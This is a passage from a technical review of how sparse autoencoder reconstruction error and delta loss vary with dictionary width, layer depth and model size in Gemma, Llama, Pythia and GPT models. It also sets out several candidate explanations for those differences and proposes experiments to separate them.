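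This supports the idea that middle layers are hard to reconstruct more strongly than the error levels do, because it doesn't depend on the choice of score. Gemma 2's wider dictionaries were trained for longer, which may confound the result. The extra training was the same at every depth, but some layers may have benefited from it more than others.

The ranking of layers depends on dictionary width because the middle layers gain less from added latents. In Gemma 3 1B, the middle and late layers are nearly tied at 16,384 latents, with content scores of 0.274 and 0.273. At 65,536 latents, the middle layer's score is 7% higher. In Gemma 2 9B, the gap between the middle and late layers grows from 11% at 16,384 latents to 21% at 131,072. Testing only narrow dictionaries could therefore miss most of the difference.

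The pattern also affects how far OpenAI's results for GPT-4 apply to other layers, because Gao and colleagues measured the GPT-4 series at a relative depth of 83%, close to the late layers in the table. If GPT-4 resembles the Gemma models, its middle layers would gain less from extra latents than the published exponents suggest, whereas its middle and late layers would differ little if it resembles Llama.

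At an L0 of 32, Llama's middle layer reaches a total FVU of 0.371 with 32,768 latents. Based on the same measurements, the early layer would need about twice as many latents to match that FVU, and the late layer about three times as many. To match the middle layer's content FVU, the late layer would need about four times as many.

For Gemma 2 9B, the conversion gives a different order of layers and a much larger disagreement between the scores. To match the early layer's 16,384-latent dictionary at an L0 of 60, the late layer needs a little over twice as many latents by either score. The middle layer needs about 7.4 times as many by content FVU, but only about a fifth as many by total FVU. The one-fifth figure is an extrapolation below the narrowest dictionary, but the middle layer certainly needs fewer latents by total FVU, because its total FVU is already lower at equal width.

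### Why two widths do not fix a curve

The conversions above stay within or close to the measured widths. Going further requires a fitted curve, but two points are too few to determine the power law's three constants. For any error floor below the lower of the two measured errors, a power law can pass exactly through both points.

The next table shows how many latents each Llama layer would need to reach a total FVU of 0.25, for three assumed floors. Every curve fits both measured dictionaries exactly.

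| Assumed floor | Layer 6 | Layer 16 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | 3.5 million |
| 0.10 | 1.3 million | 1.5 million | 5.1 million |
| 0.20 | 3.2 million | 3.5 million | 20 million |
| 0.25 or more | no width suffices | no width suffices | no width suffices |

The requirement for layer 27 varies almost sixfold across the first three rows, and the data give no reason to prefer any one of them. The wider dictionaries also have more active latents, which the fits treat as an effect of width, so all the curves are somewhat too steep.

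The early layer needs slightly fewer latents than the middle layer in each of these rows, although its error is higher at both measured widths. Its error falls faster as latents are added, so the two curves cross, at about 650,000 latents if the floor is zero. Llama's middle layer is therefore the easiest to reconstruct with 32,768 to 131,072 latents, but it may not be with a million.

The layers may also have different floors, which would matter more than anything in the table. If the floor were 0.20 at layer 6 and zero at layer 16, layer 6 would need 3.2 million latents and layer 16 would need 1.2 million. If the floors were swapped, layer 6 would need 1.0 million and layer 16 would need 3.5 million.

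Such extrapolations quickly become meaningless, as in Gemma 3 1B. With 16,384 latents, the early layer has a total FVU of 0.061. The middle layer has an FVU of 0.124 at the same width, and quadrupling the width lowers it only to 0.113. A power law with no floor through those two points would reach 0.061 at about 630 million latents. With any floor above 0.061, it would never reach that value. The data do show that this middle layer can't match the early one at any width near those tested.

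Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries with about a million latents at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Together with the two widths available at every layer, these give at least three points at an early, a middle and a later layer of each model. Three points are just enough to fit the curve's three constants, with none left to check the fit. The million-latent dictionaries may also be less fully trained than the others. Only the middle layer of each model, with seven widths, has enough points to test the curve's shape.

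### Attention and MLP outputs

The results above are for the residual stream. Researchers also train autoencoders on the output of a single attention or MLP block, but those results can't be combined directly with the residual stream results.

In Gemma Scope, the attention autoencoders reconstruct the combined outputs of all attention heads before the attention block's final matrix multiplication, and the MLP autoencoders reconstruct the MLP block's output after rescaling. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable for these outputs and the residual stream at the middle layers of both Gemma 2 models.

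FVU measures error relative to the variance at each location, so errors with the same FVU can differ in size. Suppose an MLP's output has 5% as much variance as the residual stream it is added to. If an autoencoder leaves 20% of the output's variance unexplained, its error is 1% of the variance in the residual stream. A residual-stream autoencoder with the same FVU would make an error 20 times as large.

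He et al. got a different result for Llama. Their autoencoders generally did better on the residual stream than on attention and MLP outputs, including on explained variance. They suspect that each block contributes only a small part of some features, so its output alone looks noisy. But their formula for explained variance doesn't subtract the mean, so the residual stream would also score better if it had a larger constant component, and the published score can't distinguish between these explanations.

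The effect of a token's position on reconstruction error also depends on what the autoencoder reconstructs. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error on attention outputs rises until about the hundredth token and then stays nearly flat. The error on MLP outputs peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. A test on short passages therefore favors attention outputs, because it gives more weight to the early positions, where they are easier to reconstruct.

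The clearest sign of difficult middle layers outside the residual stream comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which trained sparse replacements for the model's attention and MLP blocks. Each replacement predicts a block's output from its input rather than reconstructing an activation. All the replacements explained more than 60% of the variance, but those for attention explained less in the middle layers. The paper attributes this to more complex movement of information there, an explanation that may not apply to the residual stream of a language model.

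## How much the reconstruction costs the model's predictions

FVU measures the size of the reconstruction error, whether or not later layers use the part of the activation that is wrong. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the model and check how much worse its predictions become. Both models and layers can rank differently on this test than on FVU. In GPT-2 small, the last two layers have a lower normalized error than those just before them, but replacing their activations with reconstructions worsens the predictions most.

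### The substitution test

The test has four steps:

1. Run the language model on some text and record its loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
2. Run it again on the same text, but at one layer replace the activation at every position with the autoencoder's reconstruction.
3. Let the remaining layers continue from the reconstruction as usual.
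4. Subtract the first loss from the second. The difference is the delta loss.

Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.2 at another. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.61)/2, or 1.15. If the reconstruction lowers the first probability to 0.4 and leaves the second unchanged, the loss rises to 1.26, a delta loss of 0.11.

Delta loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it doesn't measure changes in how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong tokens. Gao and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full set of predicted probabilities before and after the reconstruction replaces the model's original activations.

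The usual test replaces one layer's activations at a time with their reconstruction, and the results can change when several layers are replaced at once. *ReSAE* (2026) describes autoencoders that learn only the part of an activation that a linear function cannot predict from other layers. In tests on Pythia-1.4B, they explained less variance than standard autoencoders but preserved the model's predictions better when several layers were replaced together.

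### Why "loss recovered" flatters poor reconstructions

Many papers convert delta loss into a percentage called loss recovered. The baseline is zero ablation, a run in which zeros replace the whole activation:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original) = 1 − delta loss / (L_zero − L_original)

Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed, along with the current token's identity. This raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the original loss is 3 and zero ablation raises it to 13, a reconstruction with a delta loss of 1 recovers 90% of the increase, even though it lowers the (geometric) average probability of the correct token by 63%.

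The baseline also makes comparisons between models or layers unreliable. The same delta loss of 0.2 gives a score of 97.5% if zero ablation adds 8 to the loss and 98.3% if it adds 12. Both measures remain in use, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), for example, reports both for a new type of autoencoder. The new type had a lower squared error than existing autoencoders in all eight main comparisons, but its delta loss was no better in two of them, both on Gemma 2 2B.

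### The cost in models of different sizes

OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. Gao and colleagues consider such scores misleading and prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss. When the reconstruction replaces the original activations, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

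The two numbers are compatible because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can undo the benefit of most of the training. If zero ablation raised GPT-4's loss by 10, which is only a guess, the missing 1.8% would be a delta loss of 0.18.

OpenAI did not publish the same measurement for the smaller models in the GPT-4 series, so we don't know whether those models would lose a smaller share of their compute with autoencoders of the same width.

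The closest substitute comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Delisle and Tan measured delta loss for nine of their middle-layer autoencoders, whose widths grow in proportion to the activation dimension. The last column is for autoencoders that use a separate term for PC1.

| Model | Latents | Original loss | Delta loss | Delta loss, PC1 bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
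| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |

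Delta loss falls with model size across the three smaller Pythia models, then more than doubles for the largest. Content FVU rises with each increase in model size, so the two measures rank the three smaller models in opposite orders.

The results look different when losses are converted to training compute, as OpenAI does. With its reconstruction, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than Pythia-1.4B's 3.190 without one. All Pythia models share their training data, so compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the 6.9B model with its reconstruction performs like a model trained with about a fifth of the compute. The smaller models lose a much smaller share. Linear interpolation between neighboring models, using the logarithm of model size, puts Pythia-1.4B with its reconstruction level with a model of about 1 billion parameters and Pythia-160M level with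 one of about 130 million. These two estimates are probably too high, because the true curve flattens as models grow.

By this measure, the largest Pythia model needs a better autoencoder than the smaller ones, which agrees with OpenAI's finding on reconstruction error. But the evidence comes from a single autoencoder, and many of its latents are rarely used. Differences in delta loss between Pythia models can also disappear with more training, as they did in the February 2026 research log.

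Gemma 2 doesn't show the same jump. When reconstructed activations replace its own, the 9B model loses only about a third of its lead over the intact 2B model, whereas Pythia-6.9B loses all of its lead over Pythia-1.4B.

A given content FVU also increases the loss more in some models than in others. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same activation dimension, and their autoencoders have the same number of latents and similar content FVUs (0.284 and 0.255), but Pythia's delta loss is 2.7 times Llama's. In Qwen-2.5-7B, handling PC1 separately cuts the delta loss by 44% without adding latents.

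### The cost at different depths

Gao and colleagues ran the substitution test throughout GPT-2 small. Normalized error worsened with depth until the last two layers, where it improved, while delta loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence kept worsening through the final layer. Across layers, they found no clear relation between normalized error and delta loss.

Part of the mismatch comes from the first token's very long vector, which the researchers suspect mainly serves as an attention sink. In most layers, the vector's normalized error is very low, but the model's prediction worsens more at that position than at others. Near the input and at the last layer, where the vector is closer to normal length, its error and delta loss are more typical.

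The evidence on depth is less precise for Gemma 2 and Llama, because the papers present delta loss by layer mainly in plots. Lieberum and colleagues use delta loss as their main measure of quality and FVU as a secondary one, but they give no table of delta losses by layer at equal width and L0.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harms predictions more than replacing the output of one attention or MLP block, although FVU is about the same. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream being the only route from earlier layers to later ones. A single block's output is usually a small fraction of the stream, so the same relative error in it harms predictions less.

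He and colleagues also plot delta loss for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wider dictionaries have lower values, but they give a number in the text only for the residual stream at layer 15, where the dictionary with about 128,000 latents raises the loss by 0.162. Their residual-stream autoencoders outperform those for attention and MLP outputs on delta loss too, which is the opposite of the Gemma result. Lieberum's argument about errors in the residual stream should also apply to Llama, so the conflict may come from how well each suite's autoencoders reconstruct the block outputs.

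### The same dictionary on different text

Delta loss depends heavily on the evaluation text. Delisle and Tan's Llama autoencoder at layer 16 has an eighth as many latents as the Llama Scope dictionary at layer 15, but its delta loss is 0.089, compared with 0.162 for Llama Scope. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder uses somewhat more active latents and had to handle only short Wikipedia passages, while He and colleagues trained and tested Llama Scope on a broad mix of web pages, books and code. The two results could therefore lead someone who needs a delta loss below 0.1 to very different conclusions about the necessary width.

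In the Gemma Scope results, delta loss varies with the kind of text even when the dictionary is held fixed. Lieberum and colleagues measured the lowest delta loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the highest on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect the European Parliament result is high because the training text was mostly English.

Delta loss can fall without the reconstruction getting better. When He and colleagues used their layer-15 dictionary on the chat version of Llama and on chat text, delta loss dropped from 0.162 to 0.090. They attribute the drop to predictions on chat text being less sensitive to errors. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a reconstruction into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages. Chat training teaches a model to write good replies rather than to predict what users will write,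 so a reconstruction's errors can happen to improve those predictions.

Delta loss can also miss rarely used features. On the chat model's replies, dictionaries trained on the original Gemma model had almost as good a delta loss as those trained on the chat version, but a clearly worse FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the original dictionaries lack some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. Someone choosing a width by delta loss alone would have little reason to add latents for such features.

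### What else changes with width and layer

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 to 1 million latents on a wider set of measures, at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The table lists the trends it reports for both models.

| Measure | What it tests | With more latents | At later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
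| Loss recovered | Whether the model's predictions survive the substitution | Improves | No trend reported |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict where it fires | Improves | No trend reported |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one replaces it | Worsens | No trend reported |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a profession classifier | Worsens | No trend reported |
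| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one category leaves classifiers for other categories intact | Worsens | No trend reported |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge | No trend reported | Worsens |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a known concept | No trend reported | Improves |

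Unlearning depends most strongly on the layer. At layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model, the score is close to zero at every width, so a wider dictionary does not make up for choosing the wrong layer.

The measures that worsen with width mostly test whether a small set of latents contains a whole concept. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a wide dictionary splits a concept among many narrow latents, so deleting a few leaves the rest in place. Wider dictionaries might also do worse because deleting a fixed number of latents removes a smaller share of them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by varying the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500 in their own dictionaries, and wider dictionaries still did worse for most autoencoder types.

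More latents therefore help preserve predictions but can make a concept harder to remove. Depth involves a similar trade-off. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that latents from later layers were better at recovering known features, even though replacing those layers' activations with reconstructions harmed predictions more. Latents from earlier layers were easier to explain with simple token patterns.

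### Ranking layers by a delta-loss target

Within a single layer, FVU and delta loss usually agree on which dictionary is better. When Gao and colleagues varied only the width and kept L0 fixed, delta loss followed a power law in the normalized error:

delta loss = c · FVU^p

The constants c and p are specific to the layer and the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders had a lower delta loss than other types at the same error. The relation also no longer held when the researchers changed k after training.

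A small difference in c can greatly change the number of latents a layer needs. Suppose two layers share the invented error curve from the first section, FVU = 2 · n^(−0.25) + 0.10, and p is 1 for both. If c is 0.50 in the first layer, a delta loss of 0.10 requires an FVU of 0.20, or 160,000 latents. If c is 0.67 in the second, the same delta loss requires an FVU of 0.15, or 2.56 million latents. The second layer is a third more sensitive and needs 16 times as many latents, although both layers would need the same number to reach any given FVU.

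The layers of GPT-2 small differ in this way. The last two look easier than the ones before them by normalized error but harder by delta loss.

In Gemma 2 9B, the claim that the middle layer is hardest is similarly fragile. With about 131,000 latents, the middle layer's content FVU is only 17% higher than the late layer's. Assuming delta loss is proportional to content FVU, the late layer would have the higher delta loss if it were over 17% more sensitive to error. The late layer is already harder by total FVU. In Llama-3.1-8B, the late layer is hardest by both scores, and greater sensitivity to error would widen the gap.

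The low ranking of early layers is more likely to hold, at least in the Gemma models, where they have the lowest content FVU. Early layers also have the lowest delta loss in GPT-2 small. No published delta losses at matched widths and L0 yet confirm the low ranking for Gemma or establish the order of its middle and late layers.

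## Why larger models and some layers might be harder to reconstruct

The results from OpenAI's GPT-4 series and the comparisons between layers don't explain why reconstruction error is higher in some models and layers. Larger models might represent more features, or their activations might contain more variance with little structure for a dictionary to learn. OpenAI also used 32 active latents for every model, which could have caused much of the increase in error with model size. The usual explanation for the differences between layers is that early activations mostly represent the current token, middle ones add information from the context, and late ones represent a prediction of the next token.

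### More features

Gao and colleagues expected that describing GPT-4's internal state would take many features because the model can do so many things. The simplest version of this idea assigns one latent to each feature, starting with the most common features.

Suppose that the i-th most common feature appears on a share of tokens proportional to i^(−1.25), and that missing a feature adds the same squared error whichever feature it is. A dictionary of n latents then misses every feature after the n-th. If the model has M features in total, the share of error that remains is approximately

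(n^(−0.25) − M^(−0.25)) / (1 − M^(−0.25))

For a model with a million features, the error falls from 0.071 with 10,000 latents to 0.025 with 100,000. For a model with a billion features, it falls from 0.095 to 0.051. The second model has a higher error and improves less with more latents, which is what OpenAI found for larger models.

But the formula also predicts that, on logarithmic axes, the error falls faster as the dictionary gets closer to including every feature. The curves fitted to GPT-4 and Gemma 2 9B level off instead, so something other than missing features probably contributes to the error.

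Rare features also need more training data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* points out that a feature that appears with probability p is missing from U independent samples with probability (1 − p)^U. Delisle and Tan used 5 million tokens. A feature that appears once in a million tokens is almost certain to occur in a set of that size, but one that appears once in 10 million has a 61% chance of being absent, in which case the autoencoder cannot learn it. Experiments with little training data could therefore underestimate how many latents a large model needs.

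However, in the same paper, reconstruction improved quickly as a small training set grew and then leveled off, both at several Llama layers and in Qwen models of several sizes. At the dictionary sizes tested, features too rare to learn from a moderate training set seem to add little to the average error, so a large model could have many of them without a much higher FVU.

### Variance with little structure

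Gao and colleagues also suspect that some of the variance has too little structure for a dictionary to learn. In their test on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with 32 active latents, the scaling exponent was −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small.

A counting argument shows why noise is so hard to reconstruct. With k active latents, each reconstruction lies in a k-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional space, and the number of slices that n latents can form grows roughly as n^k. The share of random vectors within a relative squared error D of any one slice shrinks roughly as D^((d−k)/2). For the slices to keep covering all the vectors, the product of these two terms must stay constant, which gives

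D ∝ n^(−2k/(d−k))

With d = 768 and k = 32, the exponent is −64/736, or about −0.09. This is roughly the best exponent any dictionary could sustain on noise, and OpenAI's autoencoders achieved about half that value.

The formula also implies that noise-like variance becomes much harder to reconstruct in a larger model if k stays fixed, but not if k grows in proportion to the dimension. With ten times as many dimensions, the exponent at k = 32 is only about −0.008, but it returns to −0.09 if k also grows tenfold.

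A larger share of noise-like variance would also bring the exponent closer to zero, so FVU would fall more slowly as latents are added. Suppose that two models each have an FVU of 0.30 with 10,000 latents, and that noise-like variance accounts for 0.05 of this in the first model and 0.15 in the second. If the noise-like part falls with an exponent of −0.04 and the rest with −0.26, the FVU with a million latents is 0.12 for the first model and 0.17 for the second. A single power law fitted to each model's two points would have an exponent of −0.20 for the first and −0.12 for the second. The second model would appear to need many more latents to reach a given FVU, even if both models had the same number of features.

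Engels and colleagues estimate that missing latents cause less than half of the error in Gemma 2 9B, which fits this explanation. But one model is not enough to tell whether the noise-like share of the error grows with model size.

### How features might share the latents

The simple picture with one latent per feature leaves out multi-dimensional features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examine how these features affect scaling in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A feature manifold is the set of values that such a feature can take, for example the points on a circle.

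Four latents that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct any point on a circle, usually with two of them active. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on a circle, wider ones instead learned a separate latent for each short arc. This lowers the total loss slightly because using one well-aligned latent is sparser than using two. The loss kept falling until dozens of latents were used on the circle. In a real dictionary, those latents could have represented rarer features.

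To find out when this becomes a problem, Michaud and colleagues adapt a model of how neural networks allocate capacity. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles to one another. The losses for separate features then add up. Let pᵢ be the share of tokens on which feature i appears, nᵢ the number of latents it receives and Lᵢ its average loss when it appears, including the sparsity penalty:

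total loss = Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = n

They also assume that feature frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)). If every feature needs exactly one latent, the best dictionary covers the n most common features. The remaining loss is the sum of i^(−(1+α)) over all less common features, which is proportional to n^(−α). The scaling exponent then depends only on how quickly frequencies decline.

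Now suppose that every feature can use any number of latents, with a loss of nᵢ^(−β). A small β means that the loss falls slowly and the feature can absorb many latents. In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so the benefit of one more latent, β · pᵢ · nᵢ^(−β−1), is the same for every feature. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β))

If β is 0.25, for example, a feature that is 100 times as common gets about 40 times as many latents. Substituting the frequency law gives

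nᵢ = κ · i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

The constant κ makes the allocations add up to n. Features too rare to get a whole latent are not represented, so the last represented feature is roughly number κ^(1/γ).

If α is smaller than β, γ is below 1, so the sum of i^(−γ) keeps growing as features are added, and the number of represented features grows in proportion to n. The loss falls as n^(−α), just as it does with one latent per feature.

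If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant as the list grows. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the latents, and κ grows in proportion to n. Each represented feature contributes pᵢ · nᵢ^(−β) to the loss, which simplifies to κ^(−β) · i^(−γ), so the total loss falls as n^(−β). The number of represented features grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)).

The scaling exponent is therefore −α or −β, whichever is closer to zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents represents only 25 times as many features, and halving the loss takes about a million times as many latents. A single common feature can cause this. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature could use more than one latent, yet a dictionary of 100 million latents represented just 3 million features.

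Under this model, a larger language model could have a worse exponent because its feature frequencies decline more slowly or because its common features have shapes that absorb more latents.

### Are real dictionaries in the harmful regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or shapes. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, the slope was −0.74 for the dictionary with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with about 32,000, which they interpret as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

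But under their frequency law, the slope equals −(1+α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26. α cannot stay negative over an unlimited list of features, because the average number of features active on a token would grow without limit. Frequencies must therefore decline faster somewhere beyond the measured range, but the slopes do not show by how much. Latents also may not correspond one-to-one to features.

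The evidence on β is more informative. For points on the surfaces of hyperspheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of about −0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, slowly enough to produce the harmful regime if real features had this shape. When the points also varied in distance from the center, the loss leveled off after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Real features probably vary in strength too, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds are not a serious problem.

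If many latents split one feature, they should point in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbor. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a nearly identical partner, but in the dictionary that Michaud and colleagues checked, one latent in each pair never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters.

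The measured scaling exponents can't rule out the harmful regime. The fitted exponent for Gemma 2 9B is −0.32, much steeper than −0.05, but it describes only the error above a fitted floor. A component of the error that declined with an exponent of −0.05 would shrink by 19% over the 64-fold range of widths, so part of the apparent floor could come from features that absorb latents slowly.

In real activations, sparse autoencoders do use more latents than necessary to reconstruct one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 38 to 106 latents per model jointly reconstruct PC1, although a single latent aligned with it could do so exactly. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so several partly aligned latents can reconstruct PC1 if their other components cancel. These latents make up only about 1% of live latents. When Delisle and Tan initialized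 one GPT-2 latent along PC1, the median number of these latents fell from 65 to one, but the rest of the reconstruction did not improve, and the median content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165.

### From the current token to the next one

If an early activation depended only on the current token, a dictionary with one latent per vocabulary item could reconstruct it with a single active latent. Extra latents would help a lot until the dictionary covered the vocabulary. This fits the layer comparisons, where early layers gained most from wider dictionaries. Early layers also have low error in GPT-2 small, even though Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on early layers need noticeably more tokens to converge. Equal training budgets may therefore make early layers look harder to reconstruct than they are.

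Later layers still represent token identity. In GPT-2 small, about a quarter of the latents lie mostly in a separate quarter of the dimensions, and each responds to the equivalent of fewer than 100 vocabulary tokens. The other latents each respond to the equivalent of as many as 1,000.

In GPT-2 small, the error in reconstructing what each block adds to the residual stream peaks around layer 6 of 12, which is the strongest sign of complex processing in the middle of the model. The error for the attention additions drops sharply at the last layer. The error for the residual stream itself keeps rising until near the end, perhaps because the stream accumulates what earlier layers added.

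Reconstruction error rises with the amount of preceding text in both OpenAI's and Gemma Scope's dictionaries, as would be expected if context makes activations harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues suspect that the residual stream holds more features at later positions. In Gemma, the error keeps rising for longer for attention outputs than for MLP outputs, which makes sense if attention gathers information from far back and MLPs mostly process short word sequences.

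The very low error at the first position is weaker evidence, because the long vector there is easy to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to context. The position effect also appears at other layers, but if context explains it, it should be weak near the input and stronger in the middle layers. No published figures compare the size of the effect across layers.

The idea that activations become simpler as the model finalizes its next-token prediction has the least support. Reconstruction error falls in the last two layers of GPT-2 small, but Llama's late layer is harder to reconstruct than its middle one.

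### What carries over between layers

Each layer adds to a running sum, so neighboring layers should contain much of the same information. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found that activations at adjacent layers have higher cosine similarity in larger models, after subtracting each layer's mean. They also found that single autoencoders trained on all layers of a model did about as well as separate autoencoders for each layer.

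Across 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on a single prompt, each latent's activity was mostly confined to one layer. The same direction can therefore be useful at different layers for different tokens.

Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024), in *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, got a similar result with Pythia-160M. Even a single autoencoder for all layers except the last was only slightly worse than separate autoencoders for each layer. They left out the last layer because its activations point in very different directions from those of the other layers. So a whole model may need far fewer distinct latents than its layers' dictionaries contain in total.

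These similarities imply that reconstruction difficulty should usually change gradually with depth. But Lawson and colleagues saw a sharp change in FVU between layers 4 and 5 of Pythia-410M. Massive activations could cause such a change, because a single layer's MLP can add them.

*ReSAE* separates the part of a layer's activations that can be predicted from earlier layers from the part that can't. Linear maps with an offset predicted a large share of the variance at later layers from earlier ones in both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, the predictions got worse as the distance between layers grew. Standard sparse autoencoders for Pythia had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.098 to 0.177, depending on the number of active latents. Autoencoders trained on the part the maps could not predict had an FVU of 0.168 to 0.304.

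Newly added information is harder to reconstruct than the activation as a whole, which supports the idea that layers are harder to reconstruct when they add a lot of information. Part of the gap may come from massive activations, which persist from layer to layer and are easy to predict with a linear map. The results are averages over layers, so they do not show whether the middle layers add the most.

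### Intrinsic dimension and curvature

Intrinsic dimension is another measure of how complex a layer's activations are. It counts the independent directions in which activations vary locally, and it can be much lower than the number of coordinates. A common estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In D local dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/D), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20.

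Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied a generalized version of this estimator to five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. All five have 32 layers and 4,096 activation dimensions, but the intrinsic dimension was in the tens. In four of the models, it was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it peaked later, at layers 17 to 23. All five also had a second, usually smaller peak near the last layer.

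Several of their results support the context explanation. With shuffled text, the intrinsic dimension stayed low throughout the network. The intrinsic dimension also grew during training, and its peak became more pronounced. Passages that were nearest neighbors at the peak were often far apart at the input layer, so activations at the peak no longer reflect how similar the original tokens were.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also reports that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of every model tested, with a second, late peak in some. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) finds a similar pattern and attributes the rise to the model gathering context and the later fall to the model condensing that information to predict the next token.

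*The Geometric Wall* relates these measurements to reconstruction error at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B combined. It divides the error by the squared length of the activations, without subtracting a mean, and leaves out the most extreme tokens. In the 9B model, error rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle, falls, and then rises sharply in the last layers. Intrinsic dimension also peaks in the middle, while curvature rises early and stays high.

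Curvature matters because the active latents span a flat slice of the space. The gap between a flat slice and a curved surface grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point where they touch. Across the 42 layers of the 9B model, a measure of curvature alone accounts for 93% of the variation in the scaling exponent, and intrinsic dimension alone accounts for 81%. Together, they predicted held-out blocks of layers better than any formula based only on depth.

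Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise together in real models, so the paper separates their effects with 150 synthetic surfaces. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as width increased, while curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in error at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%.

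This is the best available explanation of the differences between layers, but it has gaps. Most layers had dictionaries of only two widths, and the wider dictionaries had more training. Neither measure explains the sharp rise in error at the end of the model, where intrinsic dimension is falling and curvature is steady.

Intrinsic dimension also does not readily explain the effect of model size. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with activation dimensions from 768 to 2,048 and found that intrinsic dimension peaked at about 19 to 22 in all of them. If this also holds for much larger models, their activations do not vary in more directions locally than those of smaller models. Larger models could still need more latents because their activations cover more separate regions or lie on a more curved surface.

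### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would increase model size while keeping the number of active latents (k) and the dictionary width proportional to the activation dimension. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, the dimension rises from 512 to 4,096, so k could rise from 32 to 256. Training dictionaries with 8, 32 and 128 times as many latents as dimensions to convergence would give a curve for each model. The table shows the result expected under each explanation when the ratio of latents to dimensions is constant.

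| Explanation | k fixed | k in proportion to dimension |
|---|---|---|
| More features active per token | Error rises with model size | Error stays roughly level |
| More rare features | Error rises with model size | Error still rises, but more latents and data reduce it |
| A larger share of noise-like variance | Error rises with model size | Error still rises, and more latents barely reduce it |

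The first row assumes that the number of active features grows in proportion to the dimension.

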